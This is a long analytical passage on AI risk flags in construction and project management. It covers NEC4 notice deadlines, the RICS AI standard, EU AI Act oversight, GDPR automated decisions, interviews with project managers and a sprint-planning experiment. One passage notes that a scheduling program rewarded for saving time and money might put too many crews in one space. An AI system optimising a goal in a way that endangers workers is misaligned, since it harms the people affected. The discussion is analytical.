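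Project managers can easily misjudge the first deadline. NEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* discusses a contract with a general two-week reply period. That period does not override the specific one-week limit for answering notice of a compensation event, so a manager who relied on it could be a week late every time.

The contract's reminder system depends on the contractor sending notices at a rate the project manager can handle. Suppose software turns every risk flag into a notice and sends 40 at the start of each week, with a reminder as soon as each deadline passes. A project manager who can properly answer 15 a week would clear the first 40 in the three weeks allowed. By the end of the fourth week, 20 of the second batch would count as compensation events without anyone having assessed them, and 25 more would be added every week after that.

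No published dispute appears to have arisen from a flood of AI-written notices, but such a flood is technically possible because language models can draft notices and contract software can send them. The NEC4 short contract would be more vulnerable because a quotation takes effect as soon as the deadline passes, without a reminder.

A contractor should not send notices on this scale without checking them. NEC4 lets a contractor notify an event only if it believes the event is a compensation event, and requires both sides to act in a spirit of mutual trust and co-operation. These rules give the client grounds for complaint, but answering on time would be safer than arguing later that the notices were invalid. Automatically refusing every notice would meet the deadlines but would be hard to reconcile with the duty to assess fairly.

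According to CECA, many systems do not record these acceptances automatically, so a quotation can still appear to await a reply after it has become binding. A "super-user" then has to correct the record by hand. A project manager who relies on the uncorrected record could go on negotiating a price that the client already has to pay.

Payments carry a similar risk. If the UK payment option applies and the project manager does not respond to a contractor's payment application, the application can become the official notice of the amount due. The client must then pay that amount unless it issues a valid, timely notice explaining why it will pay less.

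FIDIC treats silence on claims differently. If the Engineer misses the deadline for a determination, clause 3.7.3 treats the claim as rejected, and the contractor can take it to a dispute board. A large number of notices could therefore lead to many disputes but would not trigger automatic payments. FIDIC does treat silence as consent in some other situations, including when a contractor submits a programme.

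Bracewell (2026), a US law firm, advises the parties to state in the contract whether a person must review an AI output before it determines a payment. It also recommends recording alerts and whether people accepted or overrode them. This advice is sensible, but a rule about reviewing outputs would not prevent a change that takes effect because nobody replied to a notice. The client could also require a named person at the contractor to approve each notice, and could have its own software warn the project manager several days before a reply is due.

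### Turning a flag into a new schedule

Automation is more promising for changing the working schedule, because that doesn't have to change what either side owes. *The socio-technical gap*, a February 2026 paper by Qureshi and Rai, proposes a "risk-to-constraint translation engine" for UK construction. It would convert risk warnings into limits on time, cost or resources that scheduling software could use.

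For the late steel, the engine might turn the flag into a rule that the contractor cannot start erecting the frame until six weeks after the planned date. Another program would then try thousands of task sequences in a digital model of the project. It might suggest bringing the drainage forward, and a manager would decide whether to approve the new plan.

Qureshi and Rai developed the idea from a review of 60 papers. They have not built or tested the engine, or yet written the algorithms that would do the translation. Their main example is an imagined groundwater leak on the Transpennine railway upgrade, so they have no results to show whether the engine would save time.

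A fixed constraint hides the uncertainty in a flag. At the 47% precision in the earlier example of 500 projects, more than half of the constraints would delay work that had no problem. A better system might first look for changes that would help whether or not the steel was late, such as starting the drainage early when the crew was already available.

The scheduling program could also find a plan that scores well but is dangerous. Qureshi and Rai warn that a program rewarded for saving time and money might put too many crews in the same space. They want the program's goals to include safety and a manager to approve the final plan. They stress that UK safety law leaves the duty with people, so the software should support decisions rather than make them.

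Their paper does not specify whether the approving manager would work for the client or the contractor, which under NEC4 can affect who pays if the flag is false. The contractor can usually move the drainage forward as part of planning its own work, and then bears the cost of a false flag. If the client's project manager orders the contractor not to start the frame, that instruction is a compensation event, so the client may have to pay instead.

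The contractor's programme can also show a delay for which the client has refused to pay. NEC's *Showing non-accepted compensation events on submitted programmes* supports including such delays. A realistic programme helps everyone plan the work, while the Completion Date still determines when the contractor has to pay damages.

Once the project manager accepts a new programme, it can still affect later claims, because NEC4 measures the next delay against it. The contractor therefore needs to choose which of the software's plans to submit. Built Intelligence's *Programme acceptance where no PM response* points out that it is a compensation event if the project manager misses the two-week deadline for replying to a programme. If the contractor then sends a reminder and hears nothing for another week, the programme counts as accepted even if no one on the client's side has read it.

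## When surveyors and EU law require a person to check an AI output

Professional rules can require a person to check an AI output even where a construction contract does not. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has such rules for its members, including the quantity surveyors who measure and check construction costs. Since 9 March 2026, a named surveyor has had to state in writing whether any AI output that materially affects their work is reliable enough to use. Surveyors can make random checks instead when a tool produces outputs in bulk. EU rules on human oversight and automated decisions do not cover most cost and schedule flags, but they can apply when software scores a person, such as a site worker or a self-employed plasterer.

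### Which outputs the surveyors' standard covers

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the rules on AI for RICS members and regulated firms worldwide. The rules don't require anyone to use AI (Ward, 2026, *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*). The main duties apply if an AI output has a "material impact" on a surveying service, which depends on whether the output can influence the service and what kind of influence it has.

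RICS's *Responsible use of AI* gives an example of an output with a material impact, which is a recommendation of which part of a building to investigate for a fault. A cost flag similarly directs a surveyor to part of a budget, so it would probably have a material impact even if it led only to a closer look. The standard describes room bookings as incidental to surveying, but says that software for drafting emails to clients may count. Some cases will be unclear. The surveyor or firm makes the first judgement, and the RICS Regulatory Tribunal has the final say.

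A firm that decides the impact is material must record its reasons. The standard does not explicitly require a firm to record a decision that the impact is immaterial, so a firm that wrongly dismisses its cost flags as immaterial may have no record that it considered the question.

Before using a tool with a material impact, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate way to do the job. It must also tell the client in writing when and why it will use AI. If it buys the tool, it must ask the supplier about the accuracy of the training data and any known gaps. Suppliers often disclose little, and the firm must then record what is missing in its risk register, which it reviews at least every quarter.

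### One cost flag

A quantity surveyor on a new hospital receives a warning flag that the heating and ventilation work, budgeted at £8 million, will probably overrun. The standard specifies what the written decision must contain. The entries on the right are invented.

| What the decision must contain | What the surveyor might write |
|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | The cost records are complete to the end of October |
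| Key concerns about reliability, including the data | The model learned mostly from offices, and a £400,000 invoice for lifts appears under ventilation |
| The reason for each concern | Hospitals need more complex ventilation, and the invoice makes spending look too high |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | Ask the supplier for results on hospitals; move the invoice and run the model again |
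| The effect on overall reliability, and whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose | Good enough to justify measuring the work again, but not to change the forecast |

An appropriately qualified and named surveyor must prepare this decision or supervise whoever does, and must accept responsibility for using the output. RICS wants a named person partly so that someone can explain the decision later. If the surveyor concludes that the output cannot reasonably serve its purpose, the client must receive that conclusion in writing, with the reasons or a summary of them. The decision covers only the intended purpose, so the surveyor would need a new decision before using this flag to change the forecast.

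The standard covers most of a structured review by requiring a named reviewer, set contents and written reasons. It does not set a deadline or require the reviewer to be independent of the team that chose the tool. The written decision also does not give anyone authority to vary the contract.

### Four hundred flags a month

Another quantity surveyor receives 400 cost flags a month from a large portfolio. At 20 minutes each, written decisions on all of them would take 133 hours, or nearly 18 working days. Under the standard, examining each output is "generally neither necessary nor proportionate" when outputs are automated or high-volume, but the firm must check random samples at regular intervals. A sample of 40 flags would take about 13 hours to check.

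Pullinger and Rowlands do not define "high volume" or say how large or frequent the samples should be. The law firm CMS expects common practice on sampling to emerge with experience (*RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors*, 2026).

A random sample is much more likely to catch a recurring fault than one that affects a single flag. If 20 of the 400 flags rest on invoices recorded under the wrong heading, a random sample of 40 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one flag has this fault, the chance is 10%. The firm remains accountable for all 400 flags, including the 360 that nobody examined.

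The surveyor also needs to decide what counts as a fault. At the 47% precision in the earlier example of 500 projects, about 21 of the 40 sampled flags would be false alarms even if the model worked as intended. A flag based on the wrong invoices is a fault in the system, but a false alarm based on correct data may be one of the expected errors. If the share of false alarms rose to 80%, the surveyor would have reason to question the whole model.

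A surveyor who samples only the flagged items cannot find overruns that the model missed. If the software scores 2,000 cost items a month and flags 400, the other 1,600 results are outputs too. Sampling some of them gives the surveyor a chance to find missed overruns before the bills arrive.

The exception depends on the number of outputs, although some can matter far more than others. One of the 400 flags might lead a surveyor to advise a client to withhold £200,000 from a contractor. The word "generally" allows for a full written decision in that case, and a careful firm would write one whenever its advice relied on a particular flag.

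### Do written reasons make surveyors look harder?

RICS staff Sawhney, Storey and Bagust argue that the written decision is not new work, because surveyors already had a duty to judge the material they rely on. This is convincing for their example, an AI summary of a lease, because the surveyor can compare the summary with the lease. A risk score is harder to judge, because the surveyor can check the cost records behind it but may be unable to tell why they produced a score of 70% instead of 40%.

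A surveyor could therefore use stock phrases. "The model may be less accurate on unusual projects" is true of almost any flag, and someone could paste it into the form without opening the project file. The entry about the £400,000 lift invoice is better evidence of scrutiny because nobody could have written it without looking at the accounts. A firm could test its reviewers by planting a few flags with known errors and counting how many they catch in their written decisions. Researchers in other fields have run similar tests with automated advice.

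Fear of a negligence claim could encourage either careful checking or defensive paperwork. RICS expects judges to take its standards into account, and CMS says this standard will inform negligence claims against surveyors. Stockdale, Miah and McCaffrey (2026), of the construction consultancy McBains, note that a firm cannot formally confirm that it complies, and they advise firms to document their compliance to protect themselves in future investigations. McBains checks AI-assisted work before it reaches clients, but Stockdale and colleagues do not report how many errors those checks have found.

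*AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) has the best figures on uptake, from early 2026, around the time the standard took effect. Its survey drew 1,883 responses from construction. About 26% of respondents did not know about the standard, and another 17% knew about it but said their organisations did not yet follow it. Only 14% reported strong or full alignment. These are respondents' own assessments, and even full alignment would not prove that anyone examined the outputs closely. One respondent worried that newly qualified colleagues were "blindly trusting" AI.

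Paul Beeston, a partner at the consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall, told RICS (2026) that automation bias was a concern and that the standard's emphasis on professional scepticism helps. *The human factor in AI-assisted decision making* (Kivlehan, 2026) describes cost auditors at the engineering firm Arcadis who use AI to review timesheets and other documents, with processing taking 75% less time than it did by hand. Arcadis's commercial director says that professional scepticism remains essential, but the article gives no error rates, so the saving could come from faster sorting, less checking or both. No published study appears to have measured whether surveyors catch more AI errors since the standard took effect.

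### When the EU would treat a project tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission estimated that these make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

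Annex III includes some tools for managing workers and some safety components of critical infrastructure. Most cost and schedule flags do neither job.

| What the tool does | Probably high-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a bridge project as likely to exceed its budget | No | It forecasts the cost of a project |
| Moves whichever crew is free to another task because steel is late | No | It does not choose workers by their behaviour or personal traits |
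| Gives weekend shifts to the workers it rates as fastest | Yes | It allocates work according to individual behaviour |
| Ranks site workers by their output | Yes | It monitors and evaluates workers |
| Forecasts when a new gas main will be finished | No | It has no safety function |
| Shuts valves in a working gas network to prevent an explosion | Yes | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |

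Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a sensitive sector is high-risk. The original AI Act defined a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. That definition might have covered more than lawmakers intended, and a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, calls for a targeted one. A system that forecasts whether a gas main will be finished late is unlikely to count as a safety component under either version, although managers could create a danger by rushing the work in response to a forecast.

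A project tool can become high-risk if its purpose changes. A contractor might start with software that predicts late tasks, then buy a version that breaks the predictions down by worker and recommends whom to keep. The new version evaluates people, even if it uses the same site records.

An employer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a manager make the final decision. The Commission published draft guidance on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, says that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes that decision. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* applies the same point to automated risk flags. A project flag can be high-risk only if its intended use appears in Annex III, which could cover a warning that a worker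 is likely to underperform but not one that a roof is likely to cost too much.

The supplier can sometimes claim an exemption from the high-risk category. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists narrow procedural tasks and improvements to work a person has already completed among the possible grounds. Software that converts handwritten timesheets into a standard format might qualify as a narrow procedural task. But under the 2024 text, a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, so a tool that builds performance profiles of workers would not qualify.

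*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the exemption for relying on the supplier's own assessment. A supplier may describe its tool as mere support for a human decision, even though busy managers follow almost everything it recommends. If the supplier wrongly claims the exemption, it may leave out the safeguards against automation bias that a high-risk system needs.

### What Article 14 requires

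Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

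Article 14 requires people to check an output before it is used only for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. The supplier of a tool that scores bricklayers must make it possible for the manager to reject a score, but Article 14 does not require the manager to write down a reason for accepting one. The RICS standard generally does require a written reason for accepting an individual output.

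*Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the Act's provision on automation bias as apparently the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias. The paper's main criticism is that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. A supplier might add a banner saying "Do not rely too heavily on this score" and claim to have complied. The manager could read the banner and still accept every score, especially with hundreds to process.

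The Act also gives the explicit duty to the supplier, who designs the screen and writes the instructions. But the employer controls some of the main causes of the bias, such as workload, training and the time allowed for each decision. The paper argues that employers should share the duty for the causes they control, and that both should take measures that actually reduce the bias. This is a plausible reading of the Act's demand for effective oversight, but the wording does not settle whether it is correct.

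Proving a breach would be difficult even then. One wrong decision does not show automation bias, because a careful manager can also make a mistake. An investigator would need to find a pattern of decisions and know what the right ones were. Timestamps could help. If a manager approved 60 worker scores in 12 minutes, they would show an average of 12 seconds each, which is hardly enough time to read a personnel file. According to the paper, enforcement will probably depend largely on experts who examine such conditions.

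The law could also lead to algorithm aversion, which Article 14 does not mention. A supplier worried about automation bias might display so many warnings that managers reject accurate scores. The paper suggests that technical standards under the Act should require suppliers to keep up with research on both problems, so that reducing one does not cause the other.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to cover the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the date for AI in products under EU safety law is now 2 August 2028. A construction company in the EU that uses an AI tool to score its workers in December 2026 has another year before Article 14 applies to the tool.

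### When a score about a person is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to such scores. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

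Under the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, Article 22 can apply even when a manager has the final word. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts and supplied the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score and got only general information. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions.

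The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant might have received no explanation, because SCHUFA would deny making the decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

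*Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. A trained manager may understand automation bias and have full authority to reject a score, yet base every decision on the score. The *SCHUFA* test depends on how much the score determined the result.

Most project flags fall outside Article 22 because they are not about a person. A forecast that a school will go £2 million over budget, for example, is about a building project. A score for a limited company is usually outside the GDPR too, since the regulation protects people. But a sole trader and their business are legally the same, so a score for the business is also a score for its owner.

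For example, a contractor in Lyon uses software to rate self-employed plasterers from 0 to 100 on their past delays and defects. The contractor's manager rejects everyone who scores below 50. A plasterer who scores 42 loses a €60,000 job without anyone reading her references. Under the *SCHUFA* reasoning, the score itself could be an automated decision if losing the job affected her significantly enough. The duties might then extend to the company that calculated the score, as they did to SCHUFA, if that company controls how it processes her data. No court appears to have applied the judgment to a construction risk score, so how far it applies here is uncertain.

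The same reasoning could apply to workers. A score that leads a contractor to dismiss a crane operator has a legal effect, but moving the operator to a different crane for a day probably falls short of the threshold. Other cases are less obvious. A model might flag a hospital project because its site manager's last three projects finished late, and the client might then demand the manager's removal. The warning about the project would then have led to a decision about one person, based on that person's record.

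The contractor in Lyon would be in a stronger position if its manager called the plasterer's previous clients, asked the plasterer about the delays and sometimes hired people with low scores. A signature alone would not strengthen its position in the same way. If the manager were a chartered surveyor whose file held only a written decision that the score was reliable, the plasterer's lawyer could use it as evidence that the contractor had drawn strongly on the score.

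## Interviews with project managers who used AI warnings

Some project managers who get an AI warning wait for the problem to pass, even when their sponsors want them to act. Fredrik Kockum's doctoral research at the University of Southampton gives the fullest account of their reasons. *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control* (Kockum, 2025) proposes two patterns of behaviour based on interviews with 22 project managers. The "Wait Effect" explains why managers carry on with a troubled project when they have AI analysis, and "Override AI bias" explains why they go against the AI to change a project's course. The interviews are good evidence of how managers reason, but not of how often they wait or whether waiting was a mistake.

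### Who took part and what they used

Kockum (2025), in *Dataset for thesis*, dates the research from January 2020 to July 2024. The published transcripts, *Interview data*, cover about 25 hours of conversation. The dated sessions with the first nine participants run from January 2020 to March 2021, well before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and most of the tools they describe are simpler than today's:

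- A consultant had used a scheduling tool that warned when tasks were likely to finish late. It combined a decision tree, which is a set of branching rules, with some machine learning.
- A project controller at a company with safety-critical products used simple algorithms inside a planning program.
- A director at an IT consultancy used software that rated clients' tasks red, amber or green.
- A software company had given a chatbot some of the work of line managers, such as chasing staff who had not reported their hours.
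- The head of a bank's analytics team ran machine-learning models that scored 800 to 900 projects.

Some of the nine interviewees knew AI warnings mainly from selling or building the tools. One sold forecasts to large construction clients, and another, a semi-retired lecturer, was building a voice assistant for project managers. Such people have a reason to praise their tools, although the bank's analyst was frank about the faults in the bank's models.

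### Escalation of commitment

Kockum studied these managers' behaviour as a possible case of escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a failing project because of what the organisation has already spent or promised. Suppose a council has spent £8 million on a new housing database and needs another £5 million to finish it, while a ready-made product would do the same job for £3 million. The council should buy the product, because it cannot recover the £8 million either way. If it spends the £5 million to avoid "wasting" the £8 million, it is escalating its commitment. But if finishing the database would cost only £2 million, the council should carry on, even if the project is late and over budget.

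*Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) describes a real case at a European bank in the 1990s. The bank budgeted 8 million for a new deposit system, but the people involved never agreed on what they were building. The steering committee replaced the project manager and asked for better reports, which did not settle the disagreement. After the forecast cost reached 20 million, the bank's IT experts explained away the past problems and described every alternative as riskier. The committee voted unanimously to continue.

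The forecast had reached 25 million when the IT director, under pressure from the incoming chief executive to control costs, proposed scrapping the project. The new chief executive halted the work for a month, cut the non-essential features and eventually got a reliable system. According to *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, from Mendoza College of Business, outside criticism or new management often prompts organisations to scale back such projects.

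Outside consultants had already warned the bank by criticising the project twice. The committee might have explained away an AI flag as well.

Researchers have proposed more than 30 causes of escalation, according to *The critical point*, a paper on the psychology of ending projects. The most common are money already spent, closeness to completion, the need to justify earlier decisions, and optimism.

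### What managers did after a warning

The consultant's scheduling tool sent a message when a task was at risk but did not suggest a remedy. The team had to work out what had gone wrong. Sometimes moving people between tasks was enough, but usually the best option was unclear. Kockum asked whether, while using the tool, the team had ever kept going because of money already spent. The consultant said it had, and that in such situations "I am in denial I guess". The consultant did not describe a particular project, so it is unclear whether anyone ignored a specific message.

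The project controller found warnings useful even though they were sometimes wrong, because they usually offered a new perspective or revealed something the team had missed. The team handled a warning from the software much like a concern from a colleague, asking what data it was based on, what the root cause was, and whether the problem needed immediate action. They scrutinized the software's warnings more closely, though, because the software might lack relevant information. The project manager then decided what to do, or took larger problems to more senior managers.

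This is close to a structured review, although the controller mentioned no deadline or written reason. The company had deliberately kept its algorithms simple. The controller saw no point in an advanced model if a manager had to ask a sponsor for action without being able to explain why.

The IT consultancy's director gave the clearest account of waiting. When a critical task turned red, senior sponsors encouraged the director to take corrective action. The director first wanted to know the best option, because moving people around could cause other problems and there would be "no going back". The original plan might still be the best one, and the situation might improve if the team waited. The director did not say how any of these cases ended.

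These reasons could justify waiting before changing the plan, but a manager could still investigate a red task the same day.

The director also had good reason to doubt some red ratings, because clients often marked a project red if it was three weeks late, whether it was planned to last three months or five years. In an earlier job, the director had let project managers override an automatic rating, but only if they justified it. Some people at new clients rejected red ratings for worse reasons, such as having already promised too much.

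### The bank and the phrase "impact on customer"

The bank's analytics team had two models. One scored each project's current state from its risks, issues, change requests and other records. If a project manager had rated a project green but the model gave it a low score, the team asked the manager why. Sometimes the project was running smoothly and the manager hadn't updated the records.

The other model forecast the score six weeks ahead, which covered three of the bank's fortnightly reports. It was less accurate when the team tried to forecast further ahead. If the forecast score dropped far enough, the bank wanted to act on the project straight away.

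The team found that the model predicted a falling score more often when a progress report contained the words "impact on customer". Reports from past projects in trouble had often included this phrase. But the model treated "no impact on customer" the same way, and many of the bank's projects affected customers anyway. A manager who heard this explanation would reasonably ask what it had to do with the project, and the team could not say, so it decided not to pass such explanations on.

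The analyst still believed the model worked, because in tests the team saw projects deteriorate after the phrase appeared. The analyst may be right, but the phrase doesn't identify a problem that a manager can fix. Deleting it might improve the score without improving the project, so managers who knew its effect could easily manipulate the score.

A current language model would rarely confuse "no impact" with "impact". It could also write a fluent explanation for a low score, but that explanation may not give the actual reason for the score.

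The team also tried to win managers' trust by showing them how earlier scores compared with actual outcomes and asking whether they agreed with the current scores. It was developing a data-quality rating for each project so that managers could see when a score relied on poor records.

### When managers cannot ignore the system

A telecoms manager described a much stricter arrangement. When the company's system showed a problem, staff had to deal with it or explain themselves to their own manager. They could choose the remedy and who carried it out, but the interviewee said, "We just can't refuse it." The system was basically a decision tree that checked facts, such as whether a user had all the services they needed. A compulsory response makes more sense for a missing service, which someone can verify, than for a forecast that may be wrong.

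Another consultant sold a prediction tool that raised a warning when the probability of a problem exceeded a threshold the team had chosen. If the model had not performed well enough, the consultant and the client discussed it and raised the threshold for next time. A higher threshold would help if the model had raised too many false alarms, but not if it had missed problems.

This consultant had also heard of people avoiding meetings to keep a project manager from learning that the schedule was in trouble. Lowering the threshold for warnings would not help a manager who avoids the news.

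### The Wait Effect and Override AI bias

The transcripts include Kockum's labels for many passages, which help to show what the two constructs mean in practice.

| | The manager carries on | The manager changes course |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI raises a warning** | Wait Effect | The manager follows the warning |
| **The AI raises no warning** | The manager follows the AI | Override AI bias |

Kockum labels the IT director's hope that waiting would pay off as escalation of commitment. The consultant with the prediction tool said that managers who have confidence in the plan wait by default, and that it takes a lot of evidence to change this. A participant from the software company agreed that doing nothing is easier at first and that interrupting a project takes "more guts". Both added that managers act quickly once they decide to.

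Kockum explained overriding to the software company's participant as a manager acting on a belief that something is wrong when the AI does not indicate a problem. The participant had described doing this when the AI's data differed from what people had reported. The participant would then switch to another plan and mark parts of the project red, even if the AI had not suggested it.

For example, the software may rate an office move green because every task is on schedule, while the manager has just heard that the landlord wants to delay the lease. The manager overrides the rating by pausing the furniture order, which is good management.

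Kockum applies the label "override AI bias" less consistently elsewhere. The consultant with the prediction tool said that teams sometimes reject the AI's analysis because they think their project is special, and Kockum gives this the same label. If the analysis was a warning, rejecting it would normally mean carrying on, which is the opposite of pulling back. The two constructs are harder to separate in the transcripts than in theory.

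### What makes managers wait or override

Kockum identifies four influences on the two patterns, and suggests that trust in AI can reduce bias. The transcripts show how each might work.

| Influence | What participants described | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Project uniqueness | Thinking that a project is too special for past ones to be a guide | Less trust in the AI and more confidence in the original plan |
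| Explainable AI | Wanting to see the reasons and data behind a warning | More trust if the reasons make sense |
| Changing project data | Relying more on the live project's figures as they build up | Less confidence in a plan that the new figures contradict |
| Unequal information | Finding that the AI and the manager have different data | More overriding and less trust in the AI |
| Trust in AI | Judging the model by how well it has performed | More willingness to act on a warning |

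Several of these influences can reinforce one another. As a project goes on, it produces data that can improve the model. Managers then trust the model more and act on its warnings sooner. They find more work that needs redoing, and the records of that work give the model more data. The reverse can also happen, as when the IT director's reports were often late, so the model used old figures and its output got worse.

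More trust helps only if the model is reliable. The consultant with the prediction tool warned of a vicious cycle in which managers learn to trust a model and it then starts making poor suggestions. Such managers might wait less but make more commission errors.

Participants disagreed about how much projects differ from one another. The first consultant thought that managers exaggerate the differences, and the IT director estimated from experience that 80% of what clients want from reports and data is the same. But the project controller's team sometimes removed a project from its database because it was too unusual, so a model may have little basis for judging similar ones. A manager who calls a project unique could test that claim by naming the difference, such as a supplier the company has never used, and checking whether the model's data include anything similar. Advocates of reference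 class forecasting ask for the same kind of evidence before anyone adjusts a budget.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Calling these patterns biases assumes that the managers should have acted differently, and that depends on how the projects turned out. In the earlier example of 500 projects, more than half of the flags were false, so a manager who waited would often have been right. A manager who overrode the model on an overrun it missed would also have been right. The participants rarely said what happened after a particular warning.

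The interviews also do not measure how often managers wait after a warning. Even if all 22 participants had said they sometimes wait, they might have done so after one warning in 20 or after nearly all of them. People may also forget the many warnings they handled without trouble, or present their delays as more reasoned than they were.

The study also cannot show that AI caused managers to wait, because it has no comparison group without AI. The European bank's committee kept a failing project going in the 1990s without AI. Warnings might make managers act sooner than they otherwise would, though still late.

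Some of the answers are hard to interpret because the interviewees used "escalation" in different senses. The first consultant meant that a project needs extra care, while the project controller meant reporting a problem through a formal process. Kockum asked the consultant with the prediction tool how escalation differed from escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a failing project, and the consultant replied that the same theory lay behind both. An answer about how often projects "escalate" may therefore have nothing to do with escalation of commitment.

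Kockum also showed some participants diagrams of the proposed causes and asked whether they were accurate. The software company's participant called one representative but "a bit academic", and had little to add. Agreeing with a researcher's diagram is weaker evidence than describing the same pattern unprompted. The diagrams' ratings of effects as strong or medium come from participants' impressions rather than measurements.

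The transcripts also need some caution. A sentence about managers seeing a project as "our little baby" appears almost word for word in the interviews with both the IT director and the consultant with the prediction tool. Both may have been responding to the same prompt, or someone may have copied the sentence into the wrong file, so it should not count as two independent accounts of project uniqueness. The transcripts also average only 68 words a minute, roughly half the pace of normal conversation, which suggests they leave out part of what people said.

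Project records could provide firmer evidence of waiting. The bank's analyst found projects whose managers reviewed a risk every month but only moved its dates forward. A company that kept such records alongside its AI warnings could measure how long managers waited and how many of the problems went away.

### Later interviews

More recent studies mostly concern other uses of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Technical Project Management*, Aschenbrenner (2026) asked five project managers about specific occasions when they had used AI, and selected 26 incidents from fields including IT, vehicle projects and cybersecurity. AI mainly helped with documents, data analysis, ideas and preparing decisions, and was most valuable in planning and carrying out projects. The problems included poor data, wrong outputs, legal limits and lack of trust.

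Aschenbrenner concludes that AI creates value in technical projects only when people check it, use professional judgement and have clear responsibility. This is reasonable advice, but 26 selected incidents are too few to show that these conditions are always necessary. For example, an unchecked summary of a routine meeting could save time.

For *Realising the Role of Generative AI Among Project Management Professionals*, Sainio, Kettunen and Abrahamsson (2026) interviewed Finnish IT project and programme managers about their daily use of generative AI. They note that evidence of actual use is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Management* (Dacre and Kockum, 2026) describes a European technology consultancy where three chatbots do work that middle managers used to do, such as monitoring hours and allocating staff. No interview study since Kockum's thesis appears to have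 followed a set of risk warnings from the first alert to the project's outcome.

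## An experiment with AI planning in a software agency

In a 2026 experiment at a digital agency, an AI-written plan missed most of the problems that later occurred. Another team, which had to hold a human session on risks after the AI wrote its plan, missed far fewer at almost no extra cost. Unlike the interviews with project managers, the experiment compared work with and without AI and recorded what happened afterwards. But only one team tried each way of planning, so the results are weak evidence of how much the human session helped. The experiment also provides little evidence about automation bias, because nobody on the AI-only team was assigned to check the plan.

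### Three ways to plan the same web page

Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026) ran the experiment on real client work at Vierra Digital, a mid-sized agency. Three teams built the same web page, each in three two-week sprints. A sprint is a fixed period in which a software team completes tasks it chose at the start. Planning usually takes the first half day, according to *Splitting User Stories Into Tasks with AI* (Pavlič, Bernsteiner and colleagues, 2026). The team breaks the work into tasks, estimates the effort and discusses what could go wrong.

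The AI was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. It did all the planning for one team, and a second team planned without it. For a third team, the AI drafted the plan and people then had to hold a session on the risks. Partway through, each team had to cope with a change in scope (what it was supposed to build).

| | AI alone | People alone | AI, then a human risk session |
|---|---|---|---|
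| Problems that occurred | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Problems the plan had identified as risks | 4 (36.4%) | 11 (78.6%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Share of work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Time to recover from the scope change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

The team lost 7.2 hours, almost a full working day, to one problem missing from the AI-only plan, a software incompatibility. Caraeni and colleagues attribute the extra rework under AI-only planning to unstated assumptions in the plan. For example, a plan may rely on two pieces of software without stating that they must work together. People can also assume that the two are compatible, but a developer who has to list the plan's assumptions has a reason to check this one before work starts.

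AI-only planning was still the cheapest, despite the missed risks and extra rework. Caraeni and colleagues want organisations to compare the total cost of delivering the work instead of the cost per story point, a unit that software teams use to estimate effort. By that measure, adding the human session cost $43, or 1%, more than using AI alone. At $50 an hour, that difference equals 52 minutes of work, so one more problem like the incompatibility would have made AI-only planning more expensive.

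### What one team per method can show

Differences between the teams could be due to the people instead of the planning. If the AI-only team had a developer who was new to the software, it might have recovered slowly from the scope change under any plan. Each team went through that change only once, and the combined team's lead over the people-only team was 36 minutes, which one long phone call could account for.

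Caraeni and colleagues also designed the combined method after they knew the results of the other two, so they could aim the human session at the weakness they had just found. That is a reasonable way to improve a method, but it makes the experiment a poor test of it. The agency had already built the same page twice, and if anyone involved in the third attempt had heard about the incompatibility, the session would have looked better at finding risks than it was.

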